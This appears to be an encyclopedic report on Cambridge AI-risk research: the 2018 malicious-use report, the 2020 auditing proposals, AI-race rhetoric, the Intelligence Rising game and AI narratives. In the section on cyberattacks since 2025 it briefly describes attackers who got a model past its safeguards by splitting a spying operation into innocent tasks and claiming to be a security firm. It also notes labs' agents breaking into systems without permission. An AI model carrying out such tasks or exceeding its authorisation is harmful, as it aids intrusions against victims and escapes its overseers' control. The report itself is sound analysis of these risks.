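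Although the programme was about long-term risk, none of the money came from the main panel of six judges. A smaller panel, the Fairness Track, recommended $233,000, and the remaining $47,000 came from an average of all the judges' estimates. The main panel gave over $1 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that had published a report co-written by Belfield and Whittlestone. The judges didn't publish their reasons, but they may have thought a think tank would turn money into policy faster than a university programme, or that AI:FAR had other sources of funding.

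Ó hÉigeartaigh was a main-panel judge the following year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). AI:FAR doesn't appear in that round's table, which lists most but not all of the grants. He may have kept his own programme out because he was a judge, but that is a guess.

AI:FAR's *Academic papers* includes studies of AI in nuclear weapons systems, agriculture and the response to Covid-19, as well as submissions to the European Commission, the American standards agency NIST and the House of Lords. In 2019 members and their colleagues sent a UN panel a proposal for international AI governance. It was one of six chosen from 108 submissions, and Belfield presented it at a UN meeting. AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* includes a role-playing exercise on AI strategy and a study of how AI might change society before it reaches human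 level.

Counting the papers on the programme's list would exaggerate its output on AI risk, because the list includes members' work on conservation science and the reliability of published research. Many of the prominent recent papers, such as those on regulating the most capable AI models, also have lead authors from other institutions and one or two Cambridge co-authors.

The newest papers on the list date from 2024, but the programme has continued since then. According to AI:FAR's *Research themes*, its members now concentrate on powerful general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. This focus is narrower than their earlier work, which included pandemic response and farming, and closer to what Ó hÉigeartaigh promised in 2015.

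### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017 experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop at the University of Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the workshop's findings and a further year of research.

Miles Brundage of FHI in Oxford and Avin of CSER were the corresponding authors. The 26 authors appear in order of contribution, so Avin's second place reflects a major role. The other three Cambridge authors, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard and Belfield, are 16th to 18th. Only Ó hÉigeartaigh gave CFI as an affiliation, alongside CSER. FHI supplied seven authors and OpenAI three. Cambridge co-led the report through CSER, and CFI's own share was small.

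*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only people who deliberately use AI to harm someone's security. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and companies cutting corners on safety to beat each other, though it described such threats as "real, important, and urgent".

The central argument of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is that AI could reduce the labour cost of attacks. A fraudster who sends the same crude email to a million people will fool very few of them. *Spear phishing*, in which the fraudster studies one victim and writes a convincing message from a supposed friend or colleague, works much better but takes skilled labour. Attackers therefore have to choose between scale and quality. If an AI system can do the research and the writing, and copies of it are cheap, they can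 have both. More people can then afford a careful attack, and it becomes worth attacking people who weren't previously worth the trouble.

Brundage and his co-authors expected AI to enable new kinds of attack as well. Software might steer thousands of small drones at once, which nobody can do by hand. They also thought distance could make people more willing to attack, because someone who uses an autonomous weapon for an assassination doesn't have to be there or look at the victim.

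They applied this reasoning to three domains of security:

- **Digital security** covers attacks on computers and their users. Besides automated phishing, the authors expected fake voices for impersonation and software that finds and exploits flaws in other software.
- **Physical security** covers attacks on people and things. Terrorists might load explosives onto commercial drones, or make self-driving cars crash by altering road signs in ways that a person would barely notice.
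- **Political security** covers surveillance, propaganda and faked videos. The authors worried most about authoritarian states, which could analyse their citizens' moods and beliefs on a large scale, but they thought democracies might also find it harder to keep public debate truthful.

One scenario is about Jackie, who manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees nobody can hack. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains, and she sees an advertisement for a train set at a shop near her house. She requests a brochure and opens it when it arrives by email. It contains malware that a freelancer wrote to suit her profile, and the malware steals her password the next time she logs in to the robot. The attackers can then log in without breaking the robot's software, which is as secure as the manufacturer promised.

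The four main recommendations are quite general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers should think about how others could misuse their work and warn the people it might affect. The field should copy good practice from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security, and a wider range of people should join the discussion. Hardly anyone would object to these recommendations, but their generality makes it difficult to say whether anyone has followed them.

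The research agenda is more specific. It includes assessing the risks of some research before publication, and *central access licensing*, under which customers use a system through its developer without getting a copy. AI companies now sell many of their most capable models this way, though they also have commercial reasons to do so.

### Cyberattacks since 2025

Much of the evidence about AI-assisted attacks comes from AI companies. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had tried to spy on about thirty targets and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers had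 split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm.

These cases fit the argument about labour well, because a few people carried out attacks against many targets at once that would previously have needed a skilled team. The 2018 report was too cautious in one respect. Its attackers still had to hire a freelancer to write the malware used against Jackie, whereas in the spying campaign the model wrote code for the attack itself.

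*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was less accurate about timing and attribution. Its five-year window closed in February 2023, two and a half years before the extortion case, although it had said that its scenarios weren't definitive forecasts. It also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace. Anthropic could trace the spying campaign because the attackers used a model on the company's own systems, where it could monitor them. An attacker running a freely downloadable model on private computers would leave no such trail, so the prediction may still come true for attacks that nobody has reported.

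The evidence isn't very independent either. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, were at OpenAI when it came out and later co-founded Anthropic, so the company that reported the attacks was run partly by people who had predicted them. The reports may still be true, but some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little about the spying campaign for others to check the 80 to 90% figure.

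Other recent incidents don't fit the 2018 framework. AI laboratories have reported that their own agents broke into computer systems without permission. The damage can look like the work of a criminal, but no person intended it. Brundage and his co-authors had deliberately separated malicious use from AI safety, which deals with unintended harm, and this was a sensible way to keep the subject manageable in 2018. But a company that finds an intruder in its network today may not know at first whether the intruder is a criminal's tool or somebody's experiment, and it needs defences against both.

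Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders is still an open question, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) does not claim to settle it. In another of its scenarios, new methods for finding software flaws first make large companies and some governments safer. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods against old phones and laptops and force tens of millions of people to pay a ransom. If that is roughly right, AI may make well-funded organisations safer and people who can't update their equipment less safe.

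### The 2020 report on checking companies' claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways to make such checks possible. It compared AI with flying, where passengers trust the laws, inspections and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its advertising about safety.

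*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* calls on developers to make *verifiable claims*, which are statements that could turn out to be false and that people can check against evidence. For example, a company could claim that its system's error rate differs by less than two percentage points between men and women, provided that somebody outside the company can test this. "We take fairness seriously" hardly qualifies.

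Some of the report's 59 authors had held a workshop on the problem in April 2019. Five people contributed equally as lead authors: Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI; Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI; Jasmine Wang, who did part of the work while at OpenAI; and Avin and Belfield from Cambridge. CFI was much more involved in this report than in the 2018 one on malicious use. Avin and Belfield had signed the 2018 report as members of CSER only, but this time they listed both CSER and CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, another co-author, also listed both. Adrian Weller, who directs CFI's programme on trust and society, was a co-author under the university's name.

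Ten of the authors worked at OpenAI and five at Google, so a quarter worked for companies that would face scrutiny under the proposals. Their jobs gave them inside knowledge of what developers could realistically do. They may also have made the recommendations more lenient, since most are voluntary for developers.

The ten proposals fall into three groups.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
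| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A task force should study how to run and pay for audits |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers should attack their own systems to find flaws, and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try out rewards for people who report flaws |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should tell others more about what goes wrong |
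| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should set record-keeping requirements for safety-critical AI |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how systems work, to help with risk assessment and audits |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and test them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips |
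| Hardware | Compute measurement | At least one laboratory should account in detail for the computing power behind a single project |
| Hardware | Computing for academics | Governments should pay for computing so that researchers can check companies' claims |

Auditing is the institutional proposal that has most influenced later debate. A developer may have good reasons to keep its data and code secret, such as protecting patients' privacy or preventing misuse, but secrecy also lets it avoid awkward questions. An outside auditor can examine the material in confidence and report whether the developer's claims are true. The paper describes four possible arrangements: an independent body with government backing and the power to punish, several agencies within one government, private expert organisations, or internal auditors whose findings the company publishes.

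An audit trail is a software example. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, investigators need records of which software version was running, what the car's sensors detected and how the company had tested the software.

Compute measurement is the simplest of the hardware proposals. Suppose two laboratories each report how much computing power they used to build a model. One counts only the final training run and the other includes all the failed attempts. Both are reporting honestly, but their figures cannot be compared. If one laboratory published a full and careful count, the others could copy its method.

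The authors acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified, and that a company can be honest about a product it shouldn't have built. They also thought governments still had to regulate, with private audits as a complement.

### Outside audits in 2026

In 2026 outside checks of AI companies appeared both in legislation and in the companies' own pledges. This went further than the 2020 paper, which had recommended only a task force to study the options. The paper probably deserves little of the credit, however. It took the idea from finance and air travel, where it was already old, and the AI industry's behaviour since then had given legislators plenty of other reasons to want inspectors.

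The report is more useful as a guide to what an audit needs. The auditor must have enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. Somebody also has to pay for the audit. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, although according to the report, firms tend to prefer financial auditors with good reputations. A law can give the auditor the power to impose penalties or to pass the findings to someone who has that power. Under a voluntary pledge, the auditor depends on the company's cooperation, which the company may withdraw when an audit would delay a valuable product.

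By the authors' own standard, a pledge alone isn't enough. The 2026 arrangements are also too new to judge by their results. A good test would be whether an auditor finds a serious problem, reports it and makes a company change its plans.

The 2020 paper noted that nobody had yet established good methods for auditing AI systems. It suggested borrowing from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers set out a safety claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. This works best when the engineers understand the machine. An auditor of a large AI model can confirm that the company ran its tests honestly and still not know how the model will behave in a situation that nobody tested.

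### What CFI gained and what it cost

Through the joint programme, CFI gained specialists in misuse, weapons and international governance, including Avin and Belfield, who were already writing about these subjects at CSER. A new centre led by a philosopher and based in the humanities could have spent years recruiting such specialists.

CFI also gained access to governments. According to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has advised the OECD, the UN and the British government "up to Ministerial level", and works with research leaders in China. Belfield has advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, according to his biography from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit. Such profiles are written to impress, and the governments may not have listened to the advice. But few academic centres of CFI's size could produce such a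 list.

It is harder to say how much of this came to CFI from outside. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to create both centres, so the partnership in some ways gave his existing research group a second affiliation. CFI could fairly claim a share of the group's work after 2016, but much of the expertise and many of the contacts dated from before then.

The main drawback was a blurred identity. This may not matter to a minister who wants advice, but a funder deciding whether to renew a grant has to know who did the work. AI:FAR describes the 2018 report as partly the work of "CSER/AI:FAR researchers", though neither that report nor the 2020 one lists AI:FAR among its authors' affiliations. Ó hÉigeartaigh's job title also varies. He was acting director of CSER from 2021 to 2023, and in April 2025 the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI still called him CSER director in the heading of his entry,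 SCAI's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2025). The text below the heading describes him as director of the joint programme. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* places him at CFI.

CFI's founders wanted to show that long-term risk belongs alongside other questions about AI. When most of the risk work also carries CSER's name, outsiders can easily conclude that CSER handles catastrophe and CFI handles everything else, which is the separation CFI was meant to overcome.

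The programme also depends heavily on a few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh has led it, judged grants, advised governments and kept up the contacts in China, and a successor couldn't simply inherit those relationships. Whittlestone's departure was a smaller example of the same problem. She was at CFI from 2018 to 2021 and co-wrote about twenty of the papers on AI:FAR's list, including the one with Carina Prunkl on the four dimensions of AI concerns. She stayed in the field, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped CFI's researchers would, and kept writing with Cambridge colleagues, but CFI lost one of its most productive researchers.

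## Warnings about the idea of an AI race

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China's government set a goal of leading the field by 2030. American officials and companies began to talk about an AI race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this talk was dangerous in itself, and Ó hÉigeartaigh still does.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's five-page paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) sets out their worries about the idea of an AI race. At the time, Cave was running CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh was running the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The paper won a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics. According to CSER, the Partnership on AI, which brings together the leading AI firms, sponsored the award.

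### Talking, racing and winning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of talking about an AI race from the danger of running one. Talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. A minister who hears that a rival country is about to win will have little patience for a safety review, whether or not that is true. Similarly, in the 1960 American election, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was actually ahead, and it went on to build many more missiles.

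An actual race adds an incentive to cut corners. Suppose two companies each need six months to test a new system properly. Both might prefer that both do the tests, but a company that skips them can reach customers first, and neither knows what the other will do. Governments in the same position could also end up fighting. An essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, summarises the dangers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw between countries: growing suspicion, and aggression such as cyberattacks or the targeting of a rival's AI staff.

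An AI race that ends without an accident or a war may still leave one company or government with power that nobody else can check, if the prize is as large as the racers believe.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked AI researchers to help reduce these risks, and looked briefly for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. This is the weakest part of their case. They accepted that race talk partly reflected real changes, since states were announcing ambitious plans and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, a shortage that better language can't do much about.

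They did not object to all competition, either. In *AGI*, slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed several separate "races", including those for talent, business applications and emerging markets, and noted that competition can drive innovation. He worried about people merging all of these into one contest with one finish line.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin, who has worked at both CSER and CFI, helped to create a game that lets people experience an AI race in a few hours. It began in July 2017 as an unstructured role-play about AI strategy, which he tried out with two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He developed it with James Fox, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who now works at Wichita State University in Kansas. In 2019 it became a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising.

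Most games have 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. A facilitator runs the game and decides what happens in the rest of the world. Each turn covers two years and goes like this:

1. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything. A government might offer visas to AI researchers or blockade Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips.
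2. The team divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", where each advance makes others possible. Safety research is on the tree too, so it uses up effort that could have gone on more powerful systems.
3. The team decides whether to keep any of this secret.
4. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once and describes the results. No team knows the others' moves when it commits to its own.

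The facilitator keeps a score of each team's money and its military, cyber and "soft" power. These scores affect whether an action succeeds, but the facilitator also uses judgement and dice. Dice also help to decide American presidential elections in the game, with adjustments for things like unemployment and foreign interference.

The most advanced technology in the game is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it has to roll for safety. Several teams often reach it on the same turn, each team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. If two teams each had a 70% chance of a safe system, the chance that both were safe would be only 49%.

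### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and insurers, among others. The three facilitators separately wrote down what they had learned, and Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, helped them group their answers. Of the four, only Avin had a post at CFI.

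The table gives some of the recurring patterns, with the rules that made room for them.

| Pattern | What players did | Relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Teams stole rivals' models and research, sometimes on the last turn | Secret actions; a score for cyber power |
| Neglect of safety | Companies lectured governments about safety, then put most of their own effort into more powerful AI | Victory conditions; safety research costs effort |
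| Attacks by the runner-up | The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing | Victory conditions; military and cyber scores |
| Broken treaties | Usually at least one party to an agreement cheated | The facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply |
| Falling stability | Global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | New technologies created problems faster than governments solved them |

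Facilitators almost always let a team choose to wait when it was about to deploy radically transformative AI. No team ever waited for safety reasons, even though many players were already worried about AI safety before they played. In some games, however, players agreed to pause before any team had got that far, and those games often ended better.

The facilitators also changed their minds about China. Players representing its government took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American one. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese "win" if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western countries. They reasoned that a government that expects to lose its independence has a motive to attack before its rival's system is running, and that a credible guarantee would remove this motive. They admitted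 that nobody yet knows how to make such a guarantee credible, since the winner could break its promise.

The role-play can't show that countries will race, because its rules put the players in something close to a race from the start. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although they were surprised by how well the game's pace had matched real progress by 2024. The three facilitators also designed the game, interpreted the results and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

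The finding about China is especially weak. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The careful, consistent Chinese government in the games was a guess by Western players, though a more flattering one than outsiders often make. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney of CFI examined the anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in American talk of an arms race.

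A game is better at showing how plans interfere with each other. A company may have a sensible safety policy and still lose everything because it neglected its computer security, as happened to players who found out on the last turn that a rival had copied their work. An official who has played such a game might ask about security earlier. But the facilitator still has a lot of influence. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a similar exercise in which the American team blocked chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. That was the moderator's opinion, and the players learned only what it was like to act on it.

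Intelligence Rising is also in tension with the 2018 paper. Its designers wanted to explore how AI might develop and make people aware of the catastrophic and existential risks, and they do this by putting players on rival teams with victory conditions. Players may leave convinced that a treaty is urgent or that the other side will cheat.

### The most dangerous fiction

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject alone, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*. By then people were making a more specific claim than in 2018, that the United States and China were racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and that the first to build it would gain a permanent advantage over the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that this story is false but could come true if enough people act on it.

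He made much the same case with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, in an article for The Wire China. They argued that China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national target, that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government mainly wanted companies to use AI, because it needed new sources of growth as low-cost exports became less reliable. In February 2025 leading Chinese specialists, with state support, had also launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

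Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, gives more evidence. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but only with a commitment to "explore development paths". The state also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national AGI project would require. Several heads of Chinese companies want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

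Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race was between American companies, which used China as a reason to avoid regulation and so led many Americans to believe that China was racing. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have made developers test powerful models for safety, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer also repeats a report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

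This is good evidence that the Chinese government had not organised a race to AGI by early 2026, but weaker evidence about what the government wants. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so their modest spending may reflect what they can buy. Supporters of the controls could read the same figures as proof that the controls are working.

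The commercial motive doesn't show whether the threat is real either, since a company can exaggerate a real threat to get a contract. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who tell this story sincerely believe it.

### The reply that the race is real

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two races, both barely under control, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers (Ferguson (2026)). Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees about the companies but not about the countries, though he and Loke expected the countries to keep competing. China can compete hard over chips, weapons and exports without believing in AGI, and an American general might reasonably call that a race.

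Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further in a 2024 essay, arguing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so that "the free world's very survival" depends on staying ahead. If he is right, slowing down unilaterally would be reckless. If Congress stopped American laboratories from training larger models for two years, Chinese laboratories, which already publish some of the strongest free models, could use the time to catch up. The dangerous systems would still be built, and American inspectors would have no access to them. Someone who cared only about safety might then prefer to keep the lead and use the extra time for testing.

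This argument also assumes that the leader would use its lead for testing, which no team at the top of the technology tree ever did in Intelligence Rising, and that winning is worth a great deal. *Against racing to AGI*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the winner could dominate the losers completely, and recommends international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wants cooperation, so a warning against slowing down unilaterally doesn't address most of what he proposes, unless cooperation is impossible.

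Some writers see advantages in speed. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps discusses how acceleration could help strategic stability, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. The collection describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

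### Can talk start a race?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes between people who happen to be racing and incentives that make racing the best selfish choice. The fact that many people are building AI very fast is evidence that they are racing, but not that they have such incentives.

Suppose a country scores 10 if both it and its rival hold back, 0 if only it holds back, and 6 if it races, whatever the rival does. Holding back scores, on average, 10 times the chance that the rival does too, so it is the better choice if the country thinks that chance is above 60%. If alarming speeches lower its estimate from 70% to 50%, it will start racing even though neither country's aims have changed. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's self-fulfilling prophecy works in the same way.

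If racing instead scores 12 when the rival holds back and 2 when it doesn't, racing is better in both cases (12 against 10, and 2 against 0), so speeches make no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the only way out is an agreement that each side can check and enforce. Aschenbrenner's picture, in which the winner takes nearly everything, is close to this one. Much of the argument about race talk is therefore about how much a country would gain by winning and how much it would fear its own unsafe AI.

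The historical record doesn't cleanly separate the two cases. China's 2017 plan helped set off American fears, so policy came before at least some of the talk. But belief in an AGI race was one reason for the export controls that the Biden administration introduced in 2022. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan.

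There is some direct but anecdotal evidence that talk of an AI race is itself harmful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening claim that America was in a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

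By 2026 the criticism had spread well beyond CFI and CSER. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argued in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. Another Cambridge group published a collection of essays against the arms-race framing. Its contributors thought the framing was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

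### The argument after September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Amodei had earlier been a leading advocate of keeping advanced chips from China. Altman agreed with him, according to the news agency ANI, and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too.

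Ó hÉigeartaigh could take this as support, since people in the race between American companies were now saying publicly that it was too fast. But the promises also fit the other side's argument. The only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to the evaluators, who needn't slow it down much, and it wanted others to join before it accepted a limit on speed.

Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after internal safety tests. No team in the game Intelligence Rising had done this at the last moment. OpenAI held the model back even though it had real money at stake, but the comparison is imperfect. The company already had another flagship model on the market, and the shelved one was nowhere near the top of the game's technology tree.

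The American government refused to slow down. President Trump said that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. People who argue that the United States must not slow down unless other countries do too would approve, but the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese officials to argue for restraint at home.

Yet on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the same US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. This is the best evidence so far for Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that there was more room for cooperation than Americans thought. The Chinese statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue, which fits the two researchers' view that Beijing is less preoccupied with superintelligence, although diplomats choose such names for many reasons. The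 two governments have not agreed to any limits, and an incident channel is also useful to rivals who intend to keep racing.

The next exchange is due by November. If China instead began to pool its computing power for a national AGI project, the evidence would still be hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner's supporters would say the race had been real all along, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could answer that years of American speeches had started it.

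## Research on the stories told about AI

CFI's researchers have studied the effects of many stories about AI, including that of an AI race. They use the term *AI narratives* for any story, fictional or not, through which people picture intelligent machines, from the Terminator films to an advertisement for a voice assistant.

*AI Narratives*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that how people talk about a new technology can significantly influence its development, its regulation and public opinion of it. This gives a centre concerned with severe risks a practical reason to study films and novels. Most people will never read a technical paper about AI, and a minister drafting a law on it may not have read one either. If they all picture a metal soldier with red eyes, some will fear the wrong thing and others will dismiss a serious warning because it sounds like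 a film.

Stephen Cave has co-edited three books from this programme: *AI Narratives* (2020), a history of imaginary machines, and *Feminist AI* and *Imagining AI* (both 2023). His most frequent co-author is Kanta Dihal, a CFI researcher who moved to Imperial College London in 2023.

### From stories to laws and research money

CFI's first large project on stories about AI was with the Royal Society, which had been asking members of the public what they thought of machine learning. Between May 2017 and May 2018 the two organisations held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI scientists, literary scholars, anthropologists, journalists and politicians. Seven authors, Cave and Dihal among them, wrote up the discussions in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). The report is not a systematic review of the research.

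They found that stories in the English-speaking West usually give AI a human body, promise either paradise or disaster, and come from a narrow range of people. There are mundane reasons for this. Films need actors, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios prefer to pay for something that resembles an earlier success. The report describes three routes by which such stories could have real effects:

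- **Research.** Stories can inspire people to enter the field. They can also create a hype bubble that draws money away from other subjects and damages public confidence when it bursts.
- **Regulation.** Politicians may believe the stories themselves, or respond to them because voters do. False fears can lead to rules nobody needs, and false hopes can leave an industry with too few.
- **Public opinion.** People who know little about the technology judge it by their own experience and the stories they have heard. They may refuse a useful medical system or trust a bad one.

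The main evidence for these routes came from earlier technologies. In 1954 the chairman of the American atomic agency promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. Images of mushroom clouds influenced how policymakers thought about the risks of nuclear energy. Some people at the workshop thought these fears had helped by making engineers take safety seriously.

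These accounts came from people who had taken part in the debates, and readers can't use them to separate the effect of a story from the effect of events. Chernobyl, for example, was enough to make people afraid of nuclear power without any film.

The project's aim is also a little uncomfortable for a centre that studies risk. The Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), called for more varied images of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology", but that confidence is only worth securing if the technology deserves it. The report itself was more careful, rejecting control of public stories as neither possible nor desirable. It recommended being open about uncertainty, hearing from a wider range of authors and holding public discussions.

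### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and the fear that comes with it.

| Hope | Fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| **Immortality:** AI lets people live much longer | **Inhumanity:** they lose their identity | *Transcendence* (2014): a scientist's mind lives on in a computer and becomes a dictator |
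| **Ease:** nobody has to work | **Obsolescence:** nobody is needed | *WALL-E* (2008): machines do everything and leave people with nothing to do |
| **Gratification:** AI satisfies people's desires | **Alienation:** people stop needing each other | "The Sandman" by E.T.A. Hoffmann (1816): a young man falls in love with a mechanical woman and goes mad when he finds out |
| **Dominance:** AI gives its owners power over others | **Uprising:** the machines turn on their owners | *The Terminator* (1984): a military computer attacks the human race |

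Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable, because whatever would fulfil them also makes the fears possible. A machine that can do all of a translator's work can free her from it or put her out of a job. Control determines which happens. A separate analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, also found that control and its loss were recurring themes in films about AI.

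The scheme is neat, but its fears are mostly about what AI does to the people who own or use it. It has no obvious place for the danger that a criminal or a hostile state will use an obedient machine against somebody else, which AI:FAR's researchers had described in 2018. It pairs the hope of dominance with the fear that the weapon will rebel, although most people targeted by a weapon would worry more about it working as intended.

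### What people in Britain told the survey

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the eight ideas on the British public in *Scary Robots*. Kate Coughlan worked at the BBC, which had commissioned a market research firm to run the survey. The firm surveyed members of a panel online, chosen to resemble the population, and weighted the 1,078 responses to correct for remaining differences.

About 85% of respondents had heard of AI, and only they answered the remaining questions. They were first asked to describe AI in their own words. Of the 622 who did, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, though they had been asked only for a description, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

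Respondents then saw each hope and fear as a single unlabelled sentence, in random order. For each one, they rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and said how likely they thought it was. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
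| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The gratification sentence described AI as a perfect friend who is always there to listen, yet almost three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues took this as evidence that people see the fear behind the hope.

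They overstated two of the results. They wrote that most respondents thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising were likely, but none of the four reached 50%. They also concluded that in some cases a majority see downsides even in utopian portrayals, though only about a third of respondents were concerned about dominance and gratification. For both results, it would be sounder to say that one group of respondents outnumbered another.

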